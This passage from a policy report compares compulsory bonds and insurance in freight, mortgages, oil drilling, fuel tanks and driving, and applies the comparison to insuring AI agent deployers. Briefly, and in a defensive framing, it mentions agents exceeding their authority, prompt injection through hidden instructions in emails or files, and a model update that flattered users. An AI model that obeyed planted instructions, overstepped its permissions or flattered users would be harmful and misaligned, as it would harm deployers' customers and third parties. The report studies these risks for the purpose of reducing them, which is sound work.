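The regulator also has to keep out deployers that never apply. Illinois began licensing medical practitioners in 1877, and a year later its Board of Health estimated that the law had forced at least 1,400 practitioners without a medical degree out of the state. An unlicensed deployer could leave Illinois and still serve its customers there. A state would therefore need merchants and payment companies to turn away unlicensed agents. The signed record of each purchase could include the deployer's licence number, which the merchant's software could check against a public register before accepting the order. This would help with purchases and payments,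 but not with an agent that breaks into another company's computers. The victim would still have to trace the agent, as Hugging Face had to, before the regulator could act.

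## Required bonds and insurance in freight, mortgages, oil drilling, fuel storage and driving

A licensing regulator has to judge for itself how safe a business is. If the law requires a bond or insurance, a surety or an insurer makes part of that judgement, with its own money at stake. The results of these requirements have varied widely across five American trades and activities. They reduced harm most clearly in Texas oil drilling and Michigan fuel storage, where the price of cover depended partly on how dangerous each business looked. Higher bonds for freight and mortgage brokers coincided with fewer brokers, but the evidence that they protected anybody is thin. Compulsory car insurance may have increased deaths.

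### Freight brokers

A freight broker finds a trucking company, called a carrier, to move a shipper's goods. The shipper usually pays the broker, who is supposed to pay the carrier. If the broker becomes insolvent before paying, the carrier has to pursue it for money owed on work already done. US law therefore requires brokers to keep a bond or trust fund that unpaid carriers can claim against.

A 2012 law, MAP-21, raised the bond required of freight brokers from $10,000 to $75,000 from October 2013. The bond covers unpaid freight charges, according to *MAP-21 Questions and Answers Updates for Brokers*, published by the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which registers brokers. At $2,000 a load, the old bond covered five unpaid loads and the new one covers 37. A broker that arranges 100 such loads a month and pays carriers after 30 days owes them about $200,000 at any time,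 so the new bond would cover little more than a third of that debt.

Reports of how many brokers left vary widely. In early December 2013, Heavy Duty Trucking's *FMCSA Revokes Around 2,000 Freight Broker Licenses* (2013) put the loss at nearly 10% of brokers. The Truckers Report's *35% of Freight Brokers Shut Down Due to Bond Increase* gave a figure of more than 7,500, but it came from the president of a brokers' association that had fought the increase. Another Heavy Duty Trucking article is closer to the higher figure, with a forecast that the number of brokers would fall about 36%, from a peak of just under 22,000 in March 2013 to fewer than 14,000 by the end of the year.

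Most of those who left had apparently earned little from brokerage, and they had moved only a small share of the country's freight. DAT, which runs an online marketplace for loads, reported record load volume that December. The departures therefore probably did little harm to shippers, though some small firms lost a side business.

The cost of the bond may explain much of this. FMCSA's *Amendments to Implement Certain Provisions of the Moving Ahead for Progress* (2013) estimated the total cost at $15.9 million a year, or roughly $720 for each of the 22,000 brokers. A company that brokers five loads a year might well stop brokering rather than pay that. But MAP-21 also added a cost for carriers that wanted to broker freight, by making them set up a separate business, and the raw counts don't show how much of the change came from each requirement.

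Some brokers may have stayed in business without a bond by calling themselves "dispatchers". The Small Business in Transportation Coalition (2020) claimed this, but it was a lobby group that opposed the bond requirement and had an interest in arguing that it didn't work. If the claim was true, carriers who dealt with these companies had less protection than before.

The increase clearly came with a large fall in the number of brokers. The main weakness of this case is that there appear to be no before-and-after figures on unpaid carriers, so it is unknown whether the increase reduced the harm it was meant to reduce.

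Ten years later, FMCSA proposed further rules because some brokers were still not paying carriers what they owed, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2023). The proposal called for the assets behind each broker's security to be readily available, so that the $75,000 would be there when carriers claimed it. California had faced the same risk of missing money when builders withdrew their deposits. The proposal also let FMCSA suspend brokers immediately in some cases and set out what sureties and trustees must do when a broker fails. The resulting rule took effect in 2026, too recently to show whether more carriers are getting paid.

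### Mortgage brokers

A mortgage broker matches a borrower with a lender and earns a fee when the loan closes. A larger or more expensive loan can bring a larger fee, even if the borrower later loses the house. By 2004 about 53,000 broker firms were involved in as many as 68% of new US mortgages. Most states required these firms to post a bond or have a minimum net worth, and by 2006 the amounts ranged from nothing in California to $150,000 in New Jersey.

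In *Mortgage Broker Regulations That Matter*, Kleiner and Todd (2009) tested whether these differences affected brokers and borrowers. For each state and year, they used the smallest sum a new firm needed to meet the bond and net-worth rules. They compared changes in that sum with changes in employment, lending and foreclosures, controlling for unemployment, income and other differences between states.

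Doubling the requirement was associated with 8% to 10% fewer brokers and other lending staff per capita and about 9% fewer subprime loans, which are loans to borrowers with poor credit. Foreclosures rose, which suggests that the missing loans were not mainly the bad ones. In one version of the analysis, an extra $25,000 of required security was associated with a subprime foreclosure rate about 0.8 percentage points higher.

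The price of a bond might keep some people out of the business. A low-risk broker paid 1% to 2% of the bond limit each year, or $500 to $1,000 for a $50,000 bond. A broker with few assets and little experience often paid 10% to 15%, or $5,000 to $7,500, if a surety would issue the bond at all. Established brokers may have welcomed this. Kleiner and Todd asked regulators and industry sources in eight states about nine increases, and found that brokers' associations first proposed five of them and state regulators the other four. Consumer groups proposed none, though their complaints sometimes prompted the industry to act.

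It is harder to explain why a bond would cause foreclosures. Kleiner and Todd suggest that fewer brokers might mean less accurate assessment of borrowers, but they have no direct evidence of this. They also point out that some apparently bad results could have a good cause. Lenders who trusted bonded brokers more might lend to riskier people at higher interest rates instead of turning them away.

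There are several reasons for caution about the whole pattern. Kleiner and Todd began with 24 kinds of broker regulation and concentrated on bonds and net worth because these had the most consistent links with outcomes, but when researchers try many variables, some will look important by chance. In a separate test of states that had adopted or sharply tightened licensing, the bond requirement had no significant link with employment. They also found no sign that earlier foreclosures had led states to adopt the rules, but that test had only 17 observations and could easily have missed a real effect. Their measure combines bonds with net worth, so they couldn't use it to tell which of the two mattered.

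Their comparison of cities that straddle a state border deserves more weight, because borrowers there face much the same housing market under different broker rules. Among ten lenders that relied almost entirely on brokers, refinancing loans were still nearly five percentage points more likely to be expensive where the requirement was $100,000 higher. A similar link for banks' loans outside their home areas, many of which probably didn't involve a broker, disappeared in the border cities. Kleiner (2008) concluded in a presentation to the US Federal Trade Commission that the results lacked "a clear causal story" but were consistent with licensing being mainly a barrier to entry.

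A later study, *Mortgage Brokers and the Effectiveness of Regulatory Oversights* (Agarwal, Ang and colleagues, 2019), is more favourable to bonds. It used data on about 449,000 loans that brokers arranged for New Century, one of the largest subprime lenders. When a state raised its requirement, the default rate fell on loans arranged by sole proprietors but did not change detectably on loans arranged by companies or partnerships.

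Agarwal and colleagues compared each broker with itself over time, so the improvement probably came from brokers changing their behaviour rather than from bad brokers leaving. The sole proprietors sent New Century fewer applicants with low incomes, short work histories or unverified earnings. Defaults had not been falling before the requirement rose. They began to fall a year later, but the effect was no longer detectable in the fourth year. The extra caution also led to higher interest rates and smaller loans, and some people who would have repaid probably got no loan.

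The two studies can be reconciled because sole proprietors arranged only about 10% of the loans in the New Century data, so better work by them would hardly change a state's foreclosure rate. Agarwal and colleagues think sole proprietors responded to the requirement because each had to meet it alone, while the owners of a larger firm could share it. Another possible reason is that a sole proprietor is personally liable for the business's debts, including repaying whatever a surety pays out. Neither reason would apply to a company with several owners that deploys AI agents, unless the surety made the owners guarantee the bond personally.

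### Oil and gas wells in Texas

A driller is supposed to plug a well when production ends, because an unplugged well can pollute groundwater. Plugging costs money and earns nothing, so a company with few assets may prefer to go out of business and leave the state with an "orphan" well. Regulators can be nearly certain that every well will eventually need plugging, so they can foresee this cost much more easily than the cost of an accident.

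From 1991, Texas required only some drillers to provide security. A law passed in June 2001 extended the requirement to all drillers, who had to comply at their first annual licence renewal after February 2002. McFarland, who writes a blog on Texas oil and gas law, explains that a driller can provide cash, a bond or a letter of credit, and that most use a "blanket" bond covering all their wells. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), the price of a bond depended on a driller's ability to pay for environmental damage and on its safety record.

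In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) compared the output of firms that had bonds with that of otherwise similar firms that did not yet need them, in the same month and at the same oil price. This was possible for part of the year because the rule took effect for each firm in its renewal month. The regulator had assigned those months, so drillers could not choose when the rule applied to them.

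Many small drillers left in the year the rule came in. Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”* gives annual exit rates for firms that were already producing before 1997. Among the smallest fifth of these firms, the rate rose from 16.5% the year before to 28.3% that year. Among the largest fifth, it barely changed, from 7.0% to 7.1%. A fifth of all Texas drillers had yearly revenue below about $27,000, so even a modest premium could take a large share of their income.

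The smaller firms' better wells mostly stayed in use. About 4% of these firms' most productive sites changed hands in a normal year, but almost 13% did in the year of the new rule. Among the smaller 80% of firms, output fell by about 5% when a firm became bonded. Larger companies with better environmental records took over most of this production. Some of the rest had come from expensive wells that may not have been worth the harm they did.

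After the rule, departing firms left about three orphan wells a month, down from about 16. Violations of water-protection rules per site fell by about a quarter, with no clear change among large drillers. Blowouts, which are uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well, fell by 69% per active drilling rig.

The figures for blowouts are the weakest evidence. Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to companies, so the figures show that the total in Texas fell but not whether bonded firms became safer. When he compared Texas with Louisiana, which had no such change in its rules, the estimated fall shrank to 51%. Louisiana has fewer small drillers and less detailed records, so this comparison is more useful for ruling out a national trend than for measuring the size of the effect.

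Some of the later fall in orphan wells may have come from the worst drillers leaving early to avoid the bond. Those that left in 2002 were still unbonded, and perhaps left their wells unplugged. A government that announces a bond requirement for AI deployers a year ahead could likewise prompt the least solvent ones to close before anyone holds security for their debts.

Even so, Texas drilling provides the best evidence in any of the five cases that it was the riskier firms that left. According to the American Economic Association's summary, the small drillers with the worst environmental records left the market, while others cut production or improved their practices. A small bond changes little unless sureties turn careless firms away or charge them much more, and Texas sureties seem to have done so.

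Even with the rule, nearly 8,900 Texas wells had no established owner in 2025, and at least eight of them had burst with brine since the previous October (The Texas Tribune, 2025). McFarland noted that the legislature had last revised the security amounts in 1991. The amounts depend on how many wells a company has (Texas Observer, *Dying Oil Companies’ Parting Gift*), so two companies with the same number can need the same bond even if one has much older and leakier wells.

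A company can also sell its old wells to a buyer who will never plug them. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) found that low-revenue US wells often pass to low-revenue firms. The wells then produce about as much as similar wells that stayed with their owners, but the new owners are less likely to plug them. Utah has responded to this kind of risk by asking for more security from companies with many low-producing wells, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *States are taking action to stop future orphaned wells* (2026). A deployer could similarly move its most dangerous agent into a new company with no assets, so the amount of security would have to depend on the agent, whichever company holds it.

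### Underground fuel tanks

Petrol stations store fuel in underground tanks, which can corrode and leak into the water supply. US law requires the owners to show that they can pay for a clean-up. They can do this by buying private insurance, but more than 30 states have run assurance funds that pay for clean-ups instead. These funds typically charge every owner the same fee, however old or leaky the tanks are.

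After Michigan closed its state fund for fuel tank leaks, tank owners had to buy private insurance, which cost more for tanks that were likely to leak. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2009) estimates that the change reduced leaks by more than 20%, preventing more than 3,000 over eight years. The Cato Institute's *Does Private Insurance Reduce Environmental Accidents?* puts the average clean-up at $125,000, so the savings came to about $400 million.

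The comparison is useful because money for clean-ups was available both before and after the change. An owner who paid to replace a rusty tank got no discount under the state fund, but got a lower premium under private insurance. Yin and colleagues attribute the improvement to owners who closed or replaced leak-prone tanks before they failed. This matches the earlier contrast between flat-priced and risk-priced insurance.

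Some owners probably closed their stations along with their tanks. A small station typically has only two tanks, and its owner might not be able to afford new ones. If so, insurance pushed out the sites most likely to leak, as the bond did with Texas drillers. The number of station closures would show how much this reduced competition, but the estimates above cover only leaks.

The estimate's main weakness is that it depends on one state's change of policy. It would be too high if something else made Michigan's tanks safer in those years and the researchers did not allow for it. It could also be too high if privately insured owners hid more leaks, since they may expect a higher premium after reporting one, while owners covered by a state fund have less to fear. But owners would have to hide many leaks to account for the 3,000, and an insurer that inspects tanks would discover some of them.

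Fines, the obvious alternative to insurance, work badly on small firms. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, argue that small firms that own fuel tanks can escape fines after a leak by declaring bankruptcy. They also find that firms ignore rules requiring precautions, even when they can be fined for it. Insurance avoids the bankruptcy problem because the owner pays the premium while the business is still running.

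### Compulsory car insurance

Most drivers could not pay for a serious injury themselves, and many US states began to require liability insurance between 1970 and 1998. Some also adopted "no-fault" laws, under which injured people claim mainly on their own insurance and are less able to sue the driver who hit them. Both changes help victims get paid but reduce what a careless driver stands to lose.

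Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws in Traffic Fatalities*, compared the states over this period and found that more insurance led to more traffic deaths. Because wealthier places might have both more insurance and safer cars, the study used changes in the law to isolate increases in insurance unrelated to local wealth or driving habits. No-fault laws increased deaths by about 6%, though NBER's *Auto Insurance and Traffic Fatalities*, a summary of the same research, gives about 10%.

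This result is surprising because the risk of being killed already gives drivers a strong reason to avoid crashes. In addition, people who buy insurance only when the law requires it tend to have few assets, so they had little to lose in a lawsuit even without insurance. Perhaps they used to drive less, or more cautiously, because they feared the consequences of a crash. The summary suggests that insured drivers may drive more as well as faster, in which case some of the extra deaths come from more driving rather than worse driving.

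The method works only if the insurance laws affected deaths through insurance alone. States that passed them may have changed other rules at about the same time, such as those on drink-driving, and with only 51 jurisdictions it is difficult to account for every change that mattered.

Later research is mixed. *On the Road Again*, which covers 1982 to 2006, found more deaths where states raised the minimum amount of cover, possibly because a higher minimum forces some drivers to buy more insurance than they would choose to. *Drivers Licenses for Unauthorized Immigrants and Auto Insurance* (2020) found that letting unauthorised immigrants get driving licences raised liability cover by about 1%. Insurance claims rose, and so did collisions in California, but traffic deaths and the severity of claims did not change detectably. These laws are an indirect test of moral hazard because they also put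 more licensed drivers on the road. Such a small increase in cover would also be unlikely to have a visible effect on deaths.

None of these studies measured whether compulsory insurance kept dangerous drivers off the road. Car insurers charge more after an accident, which should discourage some bad drivers. But a driver who can't afford the premium can drive uninsured, just as a freight broker without a bond can keep operating as a "dispatcher". The people most likely to break an insurance law may also have the least money to compensate a victim.

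### Amount, price and who left

| Case | Security compared with likely harm | Did the price follow observed care? | Were those who left riskier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freight brokers | $75,000, possibly much less than a busy broker owes | Probably only through credit ratings | Unknown, though most moved little freight |
| Mortgage brokers | About $27,000 on average in 2005, much less than one typical loan | Only loosely, through credit and expected claims | No sign of it |
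| Texas drillers | Often a small part of the cost of plugging all the wells | Yes, partly through safety records | Yes |
| Michigan fuel tanks | Insurance for clean-ups costing $125,000 on average | Yes, through the risk of a leak | Probably, since leak-prone tanks closed |
| Drivers | Minimum cover far below the cost of a death | Partly, through past accidents | Not measured |

The size of the security does not explain the results well. Texas bonds were often too small to pay for all of a company's wells, yet damage fell. Mortgage bonds were also small, and the average borrower seems to have gained little from them. Larger security would pay victims more, but none of these studies tests whether it would also make firms more careful.

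The results fit better with the idea that harm falls when the price depends on how much care the buyer takes. Harm fell clearly in the two cases where the surety or insurer examined the actual danger. Five cases are too few to prove a rule, especially since the researchers used different methods and nobody measured harm to carriers. Michigan is the most convincing example because the main change there was in how the price was set.

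The surety on a mortgage broker's bond mostly wanted to know whether the broker would repay a claim, but a broker with excellent credit can still steer people into bad loans. Borrowers who never find out that a cheaper loan was available don't claim on the bond, so the surety has no losses from which to learn which brokers are harmful. The bond's price therefore mostly depends on the broker's wealth. Harmful oil drillers are easier to identify because someone eventually notices an unplugged well, and the state keeps a record of who drilled it and which rules they broke.

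Bonds can still improve behaviour in a trade where harm is hard to see. Agarwal and colleagues found this effect among sole proprietors, and Kleiner and Todd cite a study by Barker that linked bonds for estate agents with fewer customer complaints. Like claims, however, complaints reflect only what customers notice.

### The closest parallels for deployers

A company whose agent shops or books travel for consumers is most like a mortgage broker. It chooses among sellers for a customer who can't easily check the choice, and a seller's commission may give it a reason to choose badly. A small bond priced on the company's credit would probably do little about this, while making it more expensive for new companies to enter the market.

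If the agent instead orders goods on credit, the deployer is closer to a freight broker. The supplier is a business that delivers before it is paid and knows when payment hasn't arrived, so it is likely to claim. The freight case suggests that a bond should be large enough to cover the debts a deployer builds up between payment dates, and that the money must be easy for suppliers to claim. It also suggests that companies that use agents only occasionally might stop using them rather than buy a bond, so exempting small amounts would matter more than getting the limit exactly right.

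Drillers and tank owners are the best comparison for a deployer whose agent can damage other firms' systems. Many of the victims are strangers, and Trout argues that insurers can do most to improve safety in such cases, because customers put little pressure on a company to protect strangers. Private underwriting seemed to help with this kind of harm in the Texas and Michigan cases.

AI agents, however, differ from fuel tanks and oil wells in two large ways. A steel tank changes slowly, so an insurer that knows its age and material can make a fair guess about its risk next year, which is much harder for an agent that may change overnight. Most deployers also have hardly any history, whereas Texas had years of records on its drillers' violations before it made all of them buy bonds. Until such records exist for deployers, a surety would have to rely on their credit ratings, so a bond introduced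 now might at first work like the mortgage brokers' bond, even for agents whose dangers are more like those of an oil well.

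## Insuring AI agents, and whether insurers would make them safer

Insurers have almost no claims history for AI agents. By the end of 2026, many had won permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies, and a few had begun selling policies specifically for AI. There is little evidence yet that these insurers can tell careful deployers from careless ones.

### Old policies and new exclusions

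Most business insurance predates agents and doesn't mention them. If a policy covers professional mistakes and an agent makes one, the insurer may have to pay even though it didn't consider agents when it set the price. Insurers call this silent cover. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) estimate that silent cover accounted for more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents as of March 2026. They have a commercial interest in the subject. Three of them, including Trout, work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which insures AI and maintains a safety standard for agents. Others work for the insurers QBE and Generali and the broker Aon.

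Since 1 January 2026 US insurers have been able to add a standard AI exclusion to general liability policies, which cover harm to outsiders. The exclusion applies to any system that learns from data and can create "content or responses", which includes the models behind agents. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that more than 60 insurers filed AI exclusions in 2026. By April state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Read literally, that wording would let the insurer refuse a claim over a billing error if the customer's lawyer wrongly blamed a chatbot.

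Insurers don't have to use the exclusions they file. AIG, one of the largest to file, said it had no current plans to use them. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that cyber insurers have mostly kept covering AI and clarified their wording, though some were discussing excluding losses that a single model causes at many companies. The article relies largely on insurers and brokers, who gain if customers believe that cyber policies cover agents.

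Even without an exclusion, a cyber policy may not cover a loss caused by an AI agent, because these policies usually require a security event such as a break-in. Suppose a company lets an agent into its network to repair security flaws, and the agent exploits one of them and exposes customers' data. No hacker was involved, and the agent had permission to be there. Karthik Ramakrishnan, who runs Armilla AI, told reporters that such cases are harder to place within a cyber policy. The problem is real, although Armilla sells dedicated AI cover and so benefits from doubts about cyber policies.

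CSIS also reproduces a chart, adapted from Aon's work, that compares 14 kinds of AI risk with eight kinds of business policy and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. Aon earns money by arranging cover for such gaps. The chart also doesn't show how much money is at stake in each combination, and many of the exclusions are unsurprising, such as patent risks under an employment policy. One gap matters for agents, because a company usually needs a separate crime policy to cover money it loses directly, and most companies don't have one. A company whose agent pays a fraudster's invoice may therefore have no cover.

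### Policies written for agents

In November 2026 Cowbell, which sells cyber insurance to small businesses, announced a policy for companies whose AI agents act on their behalf. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) describes it as standalone, so customers need not attach it to a cyber policy. *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) lists events that trigger the policy, including when an agent exceeds its authority, acts without a required approval, exposes data or gives inaccurate output, and when an outsider manipulates the agent. The policy covers both the deployer's own losses and claims by others.

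These triggers are broader than the promise in the hypothetical bond for purchasing agents, which did not cover every fraud committed through hidden text. But if the deployer's contract caps its liability, that cap also limits what the insurer owes the deployer's customers.

Cowbell sells the policy on a "non-admitted" basis, which gives an insurer more freedom over wording and price than the ordinary market does. That freedom helps when the risk is new. But the state funds that pay claims when an insurer fails usually don't cover such policies, so the victim depends on the insurer staying solvent.

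Other insurers have added AI cover to existing products. CFC did so in seven kinds of policy in June 2026, according to CSIS. *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage* (McGee, 2026) reports that CFC added explicit AI cover to its intellectual property policy in September. Beazley's underwriters ask how a customer governs its AI before they offer cover. Munich Re insures the performance of an AI tool that screens mortgages, after evaluating the tool itself.

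The largest dedicated policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million. Trout and colleagues consider this far too little for the biggest companies and describe the policies as expensive, scarce and often narrow. A small deployer whose worst likely accident costs $1 million needs an affordable policy that covers that accident, not a higher limit.

Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, plans to monitor every agent a company runs, block bad actions before they happen and cover the remaining risk with its own money. Having to pay for accidents would give Harbor a strong reason to block the right actions. But it had just raised $10 million, enough to pay for only ten $1 million accidents. Unless other insurers share the risk, Harbor could itself become judgment-proof.

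### From application to claim

The three-person company described earlier, whose agent updates stock records in other firms' systems, applies for $1 million of cover. Each year the agent has a 2% chance of causing $1 million of harm, and a check costing $6,000 would cut that chance to 0.5%.

The insurer starts with a questionnaire about what the agent can do without approval, which systems it can change, who supervises it and what has gone wrong before. Trout and colleagues also suggest finding out whether the person in charge understands the "rule of two". Under this rule, an agent may do no more than two of three risky things: read material from untrusted sources, see private data, and either contact outsiders or make important changes. An agent that reads suppliers' emails, sees a client's stock records and alters them does all three, so a fraudster could email it instructions to alter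 the records.

Companies often answer questionnaires wrongly, by mistake or on purpose, so the insurer may test the agent on realistic tasks and count its errors. Trout and colleagues propose using the error rate in place of the claims history that insurers lack. This should work for small, frequent mistakes but works badly for the company's agent, which fails about once in 500,000 updates. The insurer would do better to stage dangerous updates, as a licensing regulator could.

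Testers then attack the agent, for example by hiding instructions in a file it will read. This red-teaming helps the insurer judge how large a loss could be. If the company caps the number of records the agent can alter, and the cap withstands the attacks, the insurer might plan for a loss of $300,000 instead of $1 million and charge less. The lower premium gives the company a financial reason to adopt the cap, which it otherwise lacked.

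To set the price, Trout and colleagues offer a formula:

premium = (severity × probability × usage × system × sector × accumulation) / (1 − profit margin)

Severity is the cost of a failure, and probability is the chance of one each time the agent acts. The three terms after usage adjust the price for the agent's design, its industry, and accumulation, the risk that many customers will fail at once. For the company without the check, the first three terms give $1,000,000 × 1/500,000 × 10,000 updates, or $20,000. If the insurer makes no adjustment for design or industry, adds 8% for accumulation and wants a 10% margin, the premium is $24,000. With the check it falls to $6,000, so the company saves $18,000 a year by spending $6,000.

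Real discounts are much smaller than that 75%, so an insurer can price partly on care without changing what its customers do. Trout and colleagues report that cyber insurers offer up to 25% for excellent security, and that nuclear insurers have offered up to about 40%. A 25% discount on $24,000 is $6,000, the cost of the check, so the company would gain nothing by buying it. At 20% it would lose $1,200.

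Usage matters too, because it can change quickly. AIUC estimates that use of advanced AI grew about 350% a year from 2023 to 2025. If the company's use of its agent grew at that rate, from 10,000 updates a year to 45,000, its expected losses would rise from $20,000 to $90,000, but a premium fixed at the start of the year would stay the same.

Xu and colleagues used the risk score described earlier to set prices. Their software first sorts each action into a class, such as reading, writing, paying or deleting, and an agent that only reads can't generate a claim. The software then estimates the loss from the score, the customer's assets and the policy's terms. In the simulated market, this cut the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569. A small error is to be expected, because the researchers also chose the rules that determined the losses.

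They also priced real coding runs for a type of customer that was new to the method. The error fell by at least 93% for three types but by only 69% for financial customers, where the losses are largest and the sample had 41 runs. An expert reviewed 300 of the loss estimates and accepted 295 unchanged. That supports the rules for classifying losses, but the dollar amounts come from scenarios based on public incidents, not from paid insurance claims.

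Xu and colleagues argue that the method suits only agents with a defined job and limited permissions. An insurer can compare one invoice-paying agent with another, but it can't do this with an agent that may attempt anything. CSIS's case that AI is hard to insure rests partly on the range of losses, from C$812 for Air Canada's chatbot to $1.5 billion for Anthropic's copyright settlement. Comparing only similar agents answers that part of the case, because an insurer doesn't need a single price for both kinds of loss.

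Once the policy starts, the insurer has to notice changes in the customer's risk. AIUC's standard requires new performance tests every quarter. Eventually, Trout and colleagues want cloud companies and model developers to send insurers data on which model a customer uses, whether its safety filters are on and how often its agents make payments. That would be cheaper than an audit, but it would also give a few developers detailed knowledge of their customers' risks and perhaps a say in who can get insurance.

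After an accident, the insurer's first job is to stop the agent or restore an earlier version. It must then work out what happened and whether the policy covers it. If the policy excludes faults in the underlying model, the insurer might give the same instructions to the model on its own and see whether it makes the same mistake. Without records of the agent's instructions and actions, nobody can run this test, and lawyers have to argue over whether the exclusion applies.

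How a policy defines an event can matter as much as what caused the loss. Suppose a faulty update overcharges 1,000 customers by $500 each, and the policy has a $10,000 deductible for each event. If the policy treats the overcharges as one event, the insurer pays $490,000. If it treats each overcharge as a separate event, every claim falls below the deductible and the insurer pays nothing. Billions of dollars in insurance payments depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers counted as one event or two.

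### When many agents fail at once

Insurance usually works because customers' accidents happen at different times. Suppose 1,000 deployers each have a 1% chance a year of a $1 million loss. Their combined losses average $10 million a year whether they fail independently or all together. But if they all fail together, they lose $1 billion in a bad year, far more than they would be likely to lose in a bad year if they failed independently.

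| | Independent failures | All fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly loss | $10 million | $10 million |
| Loss in a once-in-a-century year | About $18 million | $1 billion |
| Extra capital needed for that year | $8 million | $990 million |
| Yearly cost of that capital, at 10% | $0.8 million | $99 million |
| Premium per deployer, before other costs | $10,800 | $109,000 |

Accumulation risk is the danger that one cause will produce many claims. Insuring more deployers doesn't remove it. If failures are independent, the average loss per deployer typically varies by about $3,100 with 1,000 deployers and about $310 with 100,000. If all deployers fail together, it varies by about $99,500 however many the insurer covers. Xu and colleagues derive a general version of this result.

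The risk from real agents falls somewhere between the two columns. Suppose a tenth of each deployer's risk comes from a shared fault, so that all 1,000 have a 0.1% chance each year of failing together. The once-in-a-century loss is then only about $17 million, and the insurer could trade profitably for decades, with no sign of the danger in its claims history, before a $1 billion loss ruined it.

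Agents could share many kinds of faults. Trout and colleagues report that three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, supply the models for more than 80% of business deployments. If three companies supplied 800 of the 1,000 deployers, at least one would supply 267 or more, and a serious fault in its models could cost $267 million. In 2025 OpenAI changed its GPT-4o model to be more agreeable, then reversed the update a week later because the model had begun flattering users and reinforcing their delusions. Researchers also found a flaw that could expose customer data through every agent on Salesforce's platform. A court ruling that expands deployers' liability could also cause losses for many of them at once.

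Failure would probably not be total, because developers run several kinds of model with different weaknesses, and many companies that build agents keep a second supplier ready. A backup is less useful when a model keeps working but makes bad decisions than when it stops working, because the company may not notice the problem in time to switch.

So far, insurers have contained accumulation risk mainly with low coverage limits and exclusions for failures at the model's developer. The exclusions leave the loss with deployers and their victims. Standard contracts cap the developer's liability at a year's fees, so a small deployer might have neither an insurer nor a developer that will cover the loss in full.

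Better pricing of individual customers doesn't solve this. In Xu and colleagues' simulation, an insurer that used agents' records but charged nothing extra for the worst cases became insolvent. With a moderate extra charge, premiums covered claims and costs only 24% of the time. A larger charge raised this to 80% but drove some customers away. The simulation allowed no outside capital, so it exaggerates the danger to a real insurer, but whoever supplies that capital will want a return on it.

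### Do insurers make their customers safer?

In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), as Trout summarises it, the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue compare insurers to regulators because both must assess harm and decide which precautions are worthwhile. In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz are more sceptical. Trout cites their work for cases in which insurers failed to control moral hazard, cut prices to win customers, or helped customers avoid lawsuits instead of accidents. Both sides accept that insurers sometimes reduce harm, but they disagree about how often and under what conditions.

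Trout's test is whether the insurer prevents more harm than moral hazard causes. Insurers should pass it more easily with small deployers than with rich ones, because many small deployers would take too little care even uninsured.

Anaesthesia offers some evidence that insurers can make dangerous work safer. US insurers and anaesthetists began pooling records of malpractice claims after premiums rose in the 1970s, and insurers cut premiums by 15% to 25% for doctors who adopted the resulting safety practices. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Trout and colleagues credit the project with much of the fall, but they don't compare doctors in the project with those outside it, and equipment and training also improved. For both reasons, the Michigan fuel-tank study remains better evidence.

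In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue that cyber insurance is the closest precedent for insuring AI, and that it mostly failed to make customers safer. They expect insurers to do well with self-driving cars, whose crashes are visible and easy to count. They are much less hopeful about agents that place unwanted orders or send money to the wrong account.

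Their first reason is a lack of data. Companies seldom have to report such failures, just as most never had to report cyberattacks. Past claims can also mislead. Cyber insurers failed to foresee the surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020 and then doubled or tripled many premiums. Trout and colleagues reply that insurers can test agents instead of waiting for claims. They point out that nuclear insurers estimated one serious accident in about 400 reactor-years, which proved roughly right, while a government report of the time put it at one in 20,000. But those insurers had engineers who could inspect about a hundred reactors, and an insurer can't send engineers to every company that pays it $6,000 a year.

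The second difficulty is judging how careful a customer is. Many cyber insurers still rely on questionnaires, partly because customers and brokers dislike intrusive checks and can take their business elsewhere. They therefore set prices mainly by revenue and industry, so a company that improves its security may save little. Agents' logs could make inspection cheaper, but an insurer that demands them may still lose customers to one that asks only for a questionnaire.

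Insurers also need to know which precautions work. Schwarcz and Wolff report that cyber insurers often don't, even after years of claims. The lawyers insurers hire after an attack sometimes prefer not to record which safeguards were in place, because the victim's customers could use that record in court. With agents, some precautions have more predictable effects. A $500 limit on each payment prevents an agent from making larger ones, but it's much harder to know whether new instructions will make the agent less gullible.

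Cyber insurers' results are less bleak than this suggests, but harder to interpret. The quarter of large US cyber insurers with the lowest loss ratios paid out about 29% of premiums on average in recent years, more than 20 percentage points below the market as a whole. During the ransomware surge, the gap in loss ratios between the best and worst quarters of insurers widened from 53 percentage points to 74. Trout and colleagues think that better pricing alone can't explain this and that some insurers must have made their customers safer. But an insurer could also achieve a low loss ratio by choosing safer customers, without preventing any attacks.

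They also cite a survey of German businesses, in which insured firms' cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years while losses across the economy rose by 250%. The survey measures harm directly, so it is more relevant than loss ratios. But firms that buy cyber insurance may take security more seriously even without it. The strongest argument for cyber insurers is probably that they get more firms to adopt a few basic protections, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login. An AI insurer might likewise get more firms to adopt payment limits and require human approval of irreversible actions.

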